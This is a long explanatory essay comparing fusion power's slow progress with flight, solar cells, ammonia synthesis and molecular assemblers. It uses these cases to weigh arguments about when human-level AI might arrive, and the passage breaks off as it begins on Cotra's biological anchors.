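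The better fuel causes two problems that the Sun doesn't have, so nobody can learn how to solve them by studying the Sun. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature, so a power station has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. The same neutrons carry four fifths of the fusion energy and gradually damage the walls.

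### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out how hot and dense fusion fuel has to be, and for how long, to give useful energy. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reviews his reasoning and collects the results of decades of experiments.

Below 50 million °C (4.3 kiloelectronvolts), a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates more energy than fusion can put back into it, however dense it is. The Sun can burn at a lower temperature because its gas is too thick for the radiation to escape quickly.

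Above that temperature, what matters is how fast the remaining heat leaks out. Each fusion produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma and heats it with 3,500 keV of energy. For n fuel nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T, the heating and the loss are:

- heating = ¼ × n² × r × 3,500 keV
- loss = 3 × n × T ÷ τ

Here τ is the energy confinement time, the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. When the two are equal, the plasma keeps itself hot, which physicists call ignition:

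n × τ = 12 × T ÷ (r × 3,500 keV)

At 14 keV, r is 2.4×10⁻²² and the right-hand side is 2×10²⁰, or about 6% more if radiation is included. A tokamak with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre therefore has to keep its heat in for about two seconds. A capsule of fuel crushed by lasers flies apart within about a ten-billionth of a second, so its fuel has to be some twenty billion times as dense as in the tokamak.

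Engineers can use the criterion to measure how far an experiment is from the goal before anyone has built a working reactor. It does not specify how to hold the plasma or what the machine will cost.

### Which energy a gain figure counts

Energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. Reported gains for the same experiment can differ greatly depending on which inputs are counted.

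The best-known case is the shot of 5 December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory at Lawrence Livermore in California. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium. Nuclear News' *Breakeven breakthrough at the National Ignition Facility* (2022) reports that 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid, according to Rev's transcript of the laboratory's briefing (2022).

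| Name of the gain | Input counted | Input in 2022 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Energy the fuel absorbs | About 0.02 MJ | About 170 |
| Scientific gain | Laser light that reaches the target | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | Electricity the lasers draw | About 300 MJ | 0.01 |

The first row uses Wurzel and Hsu's typical figure for this kind of experiment, in which the fuel absorbs about 0.9% of the laser light. The "breakeven" reported in the news meant a scientific gain above one. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the shot used about eight dollars' worth of electricity and released less than nine cents' worth of heat.

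A fourth figure, the engineering gain, matters for a power station. It is the electricity the station sells divided by the electricity it feeds back into its own equipment. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a scientific gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. A laser plant needs more because even good lasers would turn only about a tenth of their electricity into light.

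Suppose a laser plant used 2 MJ of light per shot at a gain of 100. Each shot would take 20 MJ of electricity and generate about 81 MJ, leaving 61 MJ to sell. A one-gigawatt plant would have to fire about sixteen times a second. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each shot would earn about $1.70, so the fuel capsule, now a precision-made laboratory part, would have to cost much less than that.

### Fusion on Earth since 1934

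Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fused deuterium in a Cambridge laboratory in 1934, using far more energy than they got out. The United States achieved the first large release of fusion energy on 1 November 1952, when it exploded Ivy Mike, a device that used a fission bomb to compress and heat liquid deuterium, on a Pacific atoll. The explosion released about 4×10¹⁶ joules, roughly three quarters of it from splitting uranium. Fusion released the rest, about 10¹⁶ joules, which was three billion times what NIF released in 2022.

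A fusion bomb needs to hold its fuel together only for an instant, and it doesn't have to be safe for people nearby. Controlled fusion took much longer to develop. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, reached a scientific gain of 0.64 in the 1990s. Its operators later aimed for longer runs, and in 2023 it released 69 MJ at a gain of 0.37, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

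*Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that NIF's fuel in 2022 was more than five times as hot as the Sun's centre and at more than twice its pressure for 90 trillionths of a second. NIF's best shot since then, in April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13. The Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (November 2026) still lists it as the record. The improvement came from the capsule, which has a carbon shell containing a little tungsten. The designers replaced a sharp-edged tungsten layer with one in which the concentration rises and falls gradually, so that less of the shell mixes with the fuel.

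Better capsules don't solve the problems of a power station. By May 2025 NIF had achieved a gain above one in eight shots, and the imaginary laser plant would need twice that many every second. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reported that damage to the optics had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ. If funded, an upgrade due in 2032 should raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ and produce over 30 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 12, which is still far below 100.

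ITER is designed to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity. When its members set up the project in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay* lists later dates of 2019, 2020 and 2025, and the 2024 plan moved the start of operation to 2034. The start was therefore ten years away in both 2006 and 2024, although the machine that starts up in 2034 should be more complete than the one first planned. Slides by Alain Becoulet of ITER put the first runs with deuterium and tritium in 2039, four years later than the previous plan.

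Construction has recently gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the chamber's nine sections almost six months early. The seventh followed in late November, and the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

### Private reactors at the end of 2026

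Private companies have raised a lot of money, but their published results are well behind those of the public laboratories. In April 2026 Inertia Enterprises (2026), which had just raised $450 million, announced a licence for nearly 200 of Livermore's patents and a joint effort to make fuel capsules quickly. In its announcement, the company described NIF as the only facility in the world to have demonstrated fusion energy gain. In August, Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque, New Mexico, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency that oversees nuclear weapons.

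Also in August, the company Fuse claimed the highest neutron yield of any commercial fusion firm, 1.27×10¹² neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from deuterium and tritium, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, under half a millionth of the 8.6 MJ from NIF's best shot.

Other firms have published enough to compare with the Lawson criterion. Wurzel and Hsu collected the firms' peer-reviewed results up to August 2025. Tokamak Energy's ST40 reached 9.6 keV, but it held its heat for only 12 milliseconds, which makes n × τ about a three-hundredth of 2×10²⁰. General Fusion used explosives to squeeze a plasma to nearly 200 times its original density. The plasma's temperature rose only from 600 to at most 629 electronvolts, because the electrons lost heat faster than the compression could add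 it.

Wurzel and Hsu note that most of these firms chose less proven designs because they expect them to be cheaper to build and easier for the public to accept, so the choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Possible, buildable and worth buying

The Sun is an example only of fusion confined by gravity. Experiments in 1934 and 1952 showed that fusion energy could be released on a smaller scale, and NIF confirmed that a controlled experiment could exceed a scientific gain of one.

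Engineering feasibility is only partly established. People can build a machine that releases more fusion energy than the laser light put into it, but not yet one that generates as much electricity as it uses. In December 2022 Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said a power plant might be possible after "a few decades of research" with enough effort and investment, according to Buildings.

Nobody has shown that fusion power is economically viable. ITER's cost estimate was about €15 billion in 2010, and the 2024 plan added €5 billion. If ITER had turbines and ran all year at full power, it could generate about 200 MW, worth roughly $175 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Forty years of sales would bring in $7 billion, well under half the cost of construction, before subtracting the electricity ITER uses. An experimental machine costs more than a commercial one, but even a successful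 ITER would not establish the price of commercial fusion power.

### Is general AI at least as far off as fusion?

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses fusion to argue that AGI is a long way off. Its author wrote it when ITER still planned to burn deuterium and tritium in 2035. The argument compares the two technologies on three points:

- Physicists fully understand the laws behind fusion, while nobody agrees on the rules that would make an AGI work.
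- Scientists agree that the blueprint for a fusion reactor will work, while most think that existing AI designs won't become AGI however large they get.
- Fusion has a worldwide project costing tens of billions of dollars, while the largest AI projects cost tens of millions and people often call them too expensive.

The author concluded that AGI was at least as far away as commercial fusion, and probably much further, and gave fusion less than an even chance of reaching "positive energy" by 2035.

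One commenter replied that fusion was easy and had existed for about 70 years, and that only controlled fusion was hard. An AGI might be more like a bomb than a reactor, because once it worked it would keep going without any delicate balance. How well this reply works depends on what one is forecasting. The Ivy Mike bomb achieved fusion but could not have been used as a power station. Similarly, builders may not need to control an AGI to create it, but a company that wants to rely on one does need to control it.

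The same commenter also gave an argument for the other side, that fusion arises by itself all over the universe, while we know of intelligence only on Earth. But stars are common because gravity ignites any large enough cloud of hydrogen, and a reactor can't use that method, so the number of natural examples is a poor guide to how hard the engineering is.

Other commenters disputed the premises. One said there was no consensus that tokamaks would produce practically useful energy. The author answered that about 99% of people who had studied fusion would expect that a tokamak could exceed a gain of one. Both could be right, because a practical magnetic plant needs a gain of about 20.

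Another pointed out that known laws show how hard fusion is and which approaches can't work. This is a strong objection to the first premise. For seventy years, engineers have been able to use the Lawson criterion to measure how far they were from fusion power, but that hasn't been enough to achieve it. AI has no comparable measure. The closest is Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it applies only with the right software. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared forecasting AI from available computing speed to forecasting fusion from the manufacture of magnets. ITER supports the comparison, since all its superconducting magnets are complete but it is still more than a decade from burning its intended fuel.

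The commenters also disagreed about the rate of progress. One said that experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI will take. Someone replied that people have expected thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, and have nearly always been too optimistic. Someone else recalled that Hitler planned a railway across Europe with tracks three metres apart. It needed no new technology, but nobody built it, so a clear blueprint doesn't guarantee that a project will be built.

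The premise about money has held up least well. A commenter objected at the time that ITER's cost should be compared with all spending on AI chips over the same years, not with the cost of training one model. By 2026 a single one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $35 billion to $60 billion, which is more than ITER's estimated cost and about 100 times Inertia's $450 million.

The premise about blueprints is still in dispute. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a later forum post, lists problems such as planning, continual learning and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on about half of the 16-hour software tasks it was given, which is hard to reconcile with that claim about planning. But failing on the other half shows that reliability is still a weakness, and continual learning is still missing.

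The post's forecast about fusion was too pessimistic or about right, depending on which gain "positive energy" means. NIF passed a scientific gain of one in 2022, but ITER will miss 2035. The post's main claim, however, is that AGI will take at least as long as commercial fusion, and every delay to fusion makes that claim harder to satisfy, because AGI then has to take longer too.

AI also has a commercial advantage that the post leaves out. A program that can do half of a programmer's tasks already has customers, whose payments help fund the next program, but a power company has no use for a reactor that returns only half the electricity it uses. The post would already be wrong if it had compared commercial fusion with commercial AI, but it compares fusion with AGI, and neither has arrived if AGI is defined as demandingly as Hassabis defines it.

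## Flight and other cases in which engineers tried to match nature

Engineers have struggled with fusion for seventy years, but some other attempts to match nature have progressed faster. The best known is flight. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, and in December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright flew an engine-driven aeroplane that had no feathers and didn't flap its wings.

### Engines and bird muscle

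*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that someone in the late 1800s could have forecast the aeroplane from one number, the power per kilogram of the best engines. Kokotajlo guessed this before he had the data. He then found that the Wrights' engine had about the same power per kilogram as bird muscle, and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines. Power per kilogram had risen over time, and powered flight came at about the point when engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

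There is a physical reason to expect something like this. In level flight, an engine has to supply:

power = weight × speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

The Wright Flyer and its pilot had a mass of about 340 kg and a weight of 3,300 newtons. It flew at an airspeed of about 13 metres per second, its lift was roughly seven times its drag, and its propellers turned perhaps 75% of the engine's work into thrust. It therefore needed about 8,200 W from its engine to fly, or 24 W for each kilogram of aircraft and pilot. The engine produced about 9,000 W and weighed about 80 kg, so it gave 110 W/kg. An engine that gave only 24 W/kg would have had to weigh as much as the whole aircraft, pilot included.

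The same equation applies to birds, whose flight muscles produce very roughly 50 to 200 W/kg. Inside Science reports that the mass of an aeroplane's engines is proportional to its size, much as the mass of flight muscle is in birds. A machine whose engine makes up a similar share of its weight needs similar power per kilogram of engine, so the match with muscle is probably not a coincidence.

The power per kilogram needed for flight depends on an aircraft's materials and design. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross, a very light aircraft designed by Paul MacCready, across the English Channel on about 250 W. The aircraft and pilot together weighed nearly 100 kg, so they needed about a tenth of the Flyer's power per kilogram. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best gives about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, but with modern materials and a better design,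 that was enough.

The data have gaps because Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so they understate the engines' power per unit weight, perhaps by a factor of two. The value for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this changes the overall picture, and a factor of two is small compared with how much engines improved over the nineteenth century. But an error of that size could move the date of parity with bird muscle by years, which matters if the claim is that flight followed shortly afterwards.

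A good engine was also not enough. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had an engine that produced roughly 400 W/kg, more than three times as much as the Wrights' engine. His aeroplane fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's huge steam-powered machine lifted off its test track in England, but he had no good way to control it in the air. The Wrights had spent three years learning to steer gliders before they added an engine.

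Kokotajlo's claim about the decade still holds. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an aeroplane of his own design in Paris in 1906, so powered flight would have come soon even without the Wrights. But Maxim's test suggests that it took closer to ten years than one or two to get from a strong enough engine to controlled flight.

Copying how birds fly took far longer. The first human-powered aircraft to stay up by flapping its wings, the University of Toronto's Snowbird, flew for about 20 seconds in 2010.

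### Why a complicated brain may not be hard to match

Kokotajlo used flight to attack a common argument about AI. The argument is that brains have some important property that engineers don't know how to reproduce, that evolution took a very long time to produce it, and that transformative AI is therefore far off. (Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

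He asked what the brain would look like if the problem were easy. Suppose that a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. Kokotajlo thinks evolution would still have produced the complicated brain that people have, for several reasons:

- A brain ten times as large would use about 200 W, twice what the whole body uses at rest, and would hardly fit through the birth canal.
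- A childhood ten times as long would give predators and accidents more chances to kill the child, so built-in instincts are safer than learning everything.
- Natural selection tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds intricate improvements at no extra cost.
- An animal with a blank but capable brain might not care about reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to give it the right motives and not to make it clever.

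People who watched buzzards glide without flapping didn't understand how the birds stayed up, and scientists still have no complete theory of flapping flight. Engineers built aeroplanes without first solving either puzzle.

Suppose someone thinks intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to engineer. If a complicated brain is certain in the hard case and 95% likely in the easy case, then learning that the brain is complicated lowers the probability of the easy case only from 50% to 49%. If evolution would have produced a complicated brain only half the time in the easy case, the probability falls to 33%. Kokotajlo's reasons support a figure near 95%, because the pressures he lists would act on any animal.

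He doesn't claim that every objection of this kind fails. But an objector must show that transformative AI needs the missing property, and that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after they can train large enough networks for long enough.

Kokotajlo's own example is learning from little data. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by the age of twenty, tens of thousands of times fewer than the 11 trillion that Llama 3.1 trained on. That difference alone proves little, since aeroplanes fly despite using far more energy than a bird of any size could supply. To meet both conditions, he suggested, one could argue that an AI that learns slowly can't run a company or lead an army, because by the time it has enough experience, the world has changed or its mistakes have done too much damage. One would then add that decades of research haven't solved the problem and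 that larger networks won't either. He called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency or steering of aircraft.

Later events have partly supported him. In late 2021, a program called EfficientZero reached roughly human scores on a set of Atari video games after two hours of play on each, which suggests that the problem was easier than it looked. Language models still need enormous amounts of text, but they now solve research-level mathematics problems. Running a company is a better test of the argument because it depends on learning on the job, which current models do poorly.

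Kokotajlo's critics have a stronger case against the comparison with flight than against his point about complexity. The flight equation shows why power per kilogram matters and roughly how much is enough. Nothing comparable shows that network size and training time are the right quantities for intelligence, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that he gives no argument for choosing them. Flight also evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be an easier problem.

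His claim that extra power makes a design problem easier is also weak. He imagined that with engines a hundred times better, anyone could build a crude craft with rotors at the top and its weight hanging below. Such a craft would tip over, because a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise it, as he later admitted. More power allows cruder wings but doesn't provide control. The claim is still plausible for neural networks, where larger models have often done better with little change in design.

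Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence that AI will arrive soon after computers match the brain. He says it would become strong evidence if other attempts to match nature turned out to have followed the same pattern.

### Energy used in flight

An aircraft can match a bird at flying without matching it on every measure. AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with a range of aircraft on two measures of energy efficiency: distance travelled per unit of energy, and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, to account for the weight moved.

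| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
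| P-51 Mustang, a fighter from the 1940s | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.073 to 0.092 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 112 | 1,490 |

The butterfly ranks first in the last column mainly because it weighs about half a gram, and the 747 ranks last because it weighs hundreds of tonnes. Fernandez (2020) calculated that the 747 burns 10.77 kg of fuel per kilometre, which releases 474 million joules. When it is carrying 400 passengers, that is about 1.2 million joules per person per kilometre.

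AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) found that animals were more efficient than machines on both measures. On mass times distance, the albatross scored two to eight times as high as the best machine, the 747. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, an aircraft that scored about fifty times as high as the albatross, and it now concludes that engineers beat evolution on this measure.

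The Zephyr's score isn't comparable to the others because it leaves out the energy the drone gained by recharging from sunlight every day. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 km by the energy in one full charge of the drone's batteries, about 38 million joules. The paper also gives the flight's duration as 26 days, but the US Army statement it quotes gives 26 days as the previous record and 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, as the new one.

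If the Zephyr emptied its batteries on each of 62 nights, its score falls from 112 to 1.8. It also used energy to fly by day, and if it used as much then as at night, the score is about 0.9.

We can check these scores with the equation for level flight. Rearranged, it gives:

mass × distance ÷ energy = lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency ÷ 9.8

Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that pushes the aircraft forward. A 747 has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and an efficiency of about 35%, which gives a score of 0.6, in the middle of its range. A score of 112 would need a lift-to-drag ratio of over 1,000 even with perfect motors, and the best gliders reach about 70.

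The albatross's score is also too high for flight in still air. With a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20 and muscles that turn a quarter of their fuel into work, it should score about 0.5. The rest comes from the wind, which AI Impacts didn't count as energy used. If we exclude the wind's contribution and count the Zephyr's sunlight as energy used, the bird, the airliner and the drone score within about a factor of two of each other.

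AI Impacts treats its results as weak evidence about what animals or machines could achieve, because the sample is small and neither evolution nor engineers aimed only to save energy. The Wright Flyer scored about a fiftieth as high as the albatross on efficiency, but it was still historically important. As with brains and computers, inefficiency affected how much energy flying required but didn't prevent flight.

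### Solar cells and photosynthesis

Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity, while leaves use it to split water and build sugar from carbon dioxide. Chlorophyll absorbs visible light, but about half the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths it can't use, and the chemistry loses most of the rest. Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated in 2008 that plants such as wheat could store at most 4.6% of the solar energy that reaches them, and plants such as maize 6%. Over a whole year, crops typically store about 1% or less.

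In a silicon cell, light knocks electrons loose, and an electric field inside the crystal drives them round a circuit. Commercial panels turn about 22% of sunlight into electricity. On a square metre that receives an average of 200 W of sunlight over day and night, a panel produces 44 W and a crop stores about 2 W.

The panel loses some of that lead if it has to produce something storable, as the plant does. Using the electricity to split water, at about 70% efficiency, leaves 31 W as hydrogen. In 2016, Daniel Nocera, Pamela Silver and colleagues at Harvard fed hydrogen made this way to bacteria, and estimated that with ordinary panels the system could store about 10% of the sunlight as biomass, or 20 W per square metre. That is ten times as much as a crop stores, but engineers built only the part that makes hydrogen, and the bacteria made the biomass with their own enzymes.

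A plant also grows from a seed, repairs its leaves and makes more seeds, whereas solar panels need mines, furnaces and factories. Charles Fritts made a selenium cell with an efficiency of about 1% in 1883, and Bell Laboratories in New Jersey reached about 6% with silicon in 1954, so engineers took 71 years to beat plants clearly at capturing energy. Solar power then took decades more to become cheap, with panels falling from roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, to well under a dollar now.

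### Ammonia from factories and bacteria

All living things need nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms come in pairs held together by one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. Some bacteria, many of them in the roots of beans and clover, break this bond with an enzyme called nitrogenase and make ammonia, which plants can use. Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed in the 1880s that these roots take nitrogen from the air.

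Fritz Haber, a German chemist, began work on making ammonia in 1904. He didn't copy the bacteria, whose enzyme nobody had isolated. He combined nitrogen with hydrogen directly:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

At low temperatures this reaction is far too slow. Heat speeds it up but also breaks the ammonia apart, so Haber used high pressure, which favours ammonia because two molecules take up less room than four. He demonstrated the process in 1909. Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch at the chemical company BASF then developed steel reactors that could withstand the pressure and tested thousands of catalysts to find a cheap one based on iron. The first factory opened in 1913, nine years after Haber started.

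Modern plants run at 400 to 500°C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, whereas nitrogenase works in ordinary soil. People often infer that the enzyme uses less energy, but it doesn't. For each pair of nitrogen atoms, nitrogenase uses at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and 8 electrons that the cell has to take from its food:

- ATP: 16 × 50 kJ per mole = 800 kJ
- Electrons, valued as four molecules of hydrogen: 4 × 242 kJ = 970 kJ
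- Total: 1,770 kJ for 34 grams of ammonia, or about 52 billion joules per tonne

The most efficient factories that use natural gas need about 28 billion joules to make a tonne of ammonia, including the energy in the gas that supplies the hydrogen. Ammonia factories now fix about as much nitrogen as all the bacteria on land, and a large share of humanity depends on food grown with it.

Nitrogenase still has one advantage for farmers, because it makes fertiliser at the root, with no factory, pipeline or lorry. Chemists have tried for decades to make a catalyst that works under such mild conditions. In 2019 Yoshiaki Nishibayashi's group in Tokyo reported a molybdenum compound that made nearly two molecules of ammonia a second per molecule of catalyst at room temperature, about as fast as the enzyme. But the reaction consumes samarium diiodide, which is far too expensive for making fertiliser.

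This case supports Kokotajlo's point about complexity. Chemists worked out the structure of the enzyme's active part only in the 1990s, and identified the atom at its centre in 2011, almost a century after the first factory opened.

### Drexler, Smalley and molecular assemblers

The cell also contains machines that build other molecules. A ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order specified by a genetic message, at up to about 20 a second in bacteria. In 1981 the American engineer Eric Drexler cited such machinery as proof that people could build molecular machines. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", devices that would place reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them and could build almost any stable object, including copies of themselves. He supposed that an assembler might contain a billion atoms and handle a million a second. It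 would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, denied that such a device could work. He gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. To guide a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site, and there would be no room for that many "fingers", since the fingers are made of atoms too. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them.

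Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules reliably without fingers of this kind. The two men published an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, in which Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. He argued that if it worked in water, it could make the materials of living things but not steel or silicon, and that if it didn't, Drexler had to describe a chemistry that nobody knew.

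Drexler said that his machines would work without water, using mechanical arms and conveyors to keep each molecule away from everything except its intended partner. That answers the objection about fingers, but it makes the machines less like a ribosome, which works in liquid, where amino acids drift into place by random motion. Folded proteins are also soft. So although the ribosome is strong evidence that a programmable machine can build proteins, it is much weaker evidence that a stiff arm in a vacuum can build diamond.

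Smalley didn't prove his claim either. Chemists had already shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water, and a problem with one imagined design doesn't rule out others. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such systems, and recommended experiments.

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and the experiments since then are far from one. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester built an artificial molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does. It joined three and took about 12 hours for each bond, so the ribosome is nearly a million times faster. The part of Drexler's plan closest to nature, designing new proteins as a first step, has done better. He suggested it in 1981, and in 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle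 made a protein with a shape not known in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

### How the measure decides the winner

Depending on the measure, either side can win in almost every one of these cases.

| Function | Measure | Which is ahead | Time from serious attempt to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Speed and load | Aircraft | 104 years from George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799 to the Wrights |
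| Flight | Mass × distance per energy, in still air | Roughly equal | About 40 years more, to aircraft like the P-51 |
| Flight | Distance per energy | Butterfly | Not yet |
| Capturing sunlight | Share of energy captured | Solar cells | 71 years, 1883 to 1954 |
| Capturing sunlight | Making food without a factory | Plants | Not yet |
| Fixing nitrogen | Energy per tonne | Haber–Bosch | 9 years to the first factory, longer to beat the enzyme on energy |
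| Fixing nitrogen | Cheap production in ordinary soil | Nitrogenase | Not yet |
| Building molecules to order | Bonds per second for one machine | Ribosome | Not yet, 45 years after Drexler's proposal |

*Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a satire written partly by the language model GPT-3, makes fun of judging a machine by everything its natural counterpart does. It calls birds the only "general" flyers and dismisses aircraft as too specialised. Airliners indeed can't do most of what birds do, such as perch on a twig or lay an egg, but airlines don't need them to.

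Engineers usually outperformed nature by dropping requirements that living things can't avoid. A jet doesn't have to feed itself, a solar panel doesn't have to grow, and an ammonia factory can use heat that would kill a cell. Engineers also used a different mechanism from nature's in each case. Drexler's assembler is harder to build partly because he wanted to keep the most demanding requirements, which are that one machine should make almost anything, including a copy of itself.

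Anyone who compares a machine with a brain also has to choose which requirements to keep. The fair procedure is to name the task and the measure before checking which performs better.

### The missing failures

Successes like the aeroplane are famous because they changed the world, but few people remember the attempts that failed. For example, the Canadian company Nexia bred goats whose milk contained spider-silk protein, which it hoped to spin into very strong fibres. It went bankrupt in 2009.

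The resulting bias can be large. Suppose engineers have made 40 serious attempts to match something in nature, and 10 have succeeded. If people remember nine of the successes but only three of the failures, their list shows a success rate of 75%, although the true rate is 25%.

Waiting times are biased too, because the average covers only finished cases and so leaves out fusion and assemblers, which have not yet been achieved. The starting date is also a matter of judgement. If the first serious attempt at flight was Otto Lilienthal's glider flights, which began in 1891, flight took 12 years rather than 104.

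A less biased sample would start from functions chosen without regard to whether anyone had matched them. *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) announced a project of this kind, which had no results at the time. The project's later plan lists functions such as sticking to surfaces, lifting heavy things, stretching and extracting energy from sunlight. For each function, AI Impacts wanted to find the best natural and engineered solutions and measure how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, equal it and then double it. Such data could show whether flight is typical, which Kokotajlo needs to know before he can treat it as more than weak evidence.

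## Predicting the date of human-level AI from brain comparisons

If AI follows the pattern that Kokotajlo found in flight, it should arrive soon after computers match the brain. Several forecasters have tried to calculate when that will be. They choose an amount of computation that they think is enough, project how fast its price will fall, and read off the year when someone can afford it:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computation needed ÷ computation affordable now)

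In 2009, Hans Moravec forecast that home computers would match the brain's speed in 20 or 30 years, according to Grace (2015). He estimated that a home computer ran at about 10¹⁰ instructions per second and a brain at 10¹⁴, a gap of 10,000 times, or 13.3 doublings. Closing that gap takes 20 years if speed for the price doubles every 18 months, and 30 years if it doubles every 27 months.

These predicted dates seem robust because they depend on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power. If that estimate is ten times too low, the predicted date is too early by only 3.3 doublings, or about five years at 18 months each. An error in the doubling time changes the date more because it affects every doubling. The method also assumes that human-level AI needs only more computation.

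### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a brain does 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate, which he based on the retina, to 10¹⁴ and expected supercomputers to be more than fast enough within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what millions of people could already do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when the computer needed for each one cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

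Moravec thought hardware was the main constraint because robots had improved whenever their computers did. At a million instructions per second, a vision program could follow a white line. At 100 million it could follow a road, and at a billion it could build a rough three-dimensional picture of its surroundings.

He also cited Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at 3×10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and suggested that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's ability to chess. This is weak support, because he had no separate measurement of that fraction.

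The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2×10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach this in 2023. He has long predicted human-level machines for 2029. Foresight Institute's *HEPP Human Equivalent Processing Power* explains that his figure is higher than Moravec's because he expected engineers to copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level, while Moravec expected them to find shortcuts. At the institute's rate of progress, about 300 times more computing power per decade for the same price, the 200-fold difference between their estimates delays the date by only nine years.

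### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like machine. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with that year's methods.

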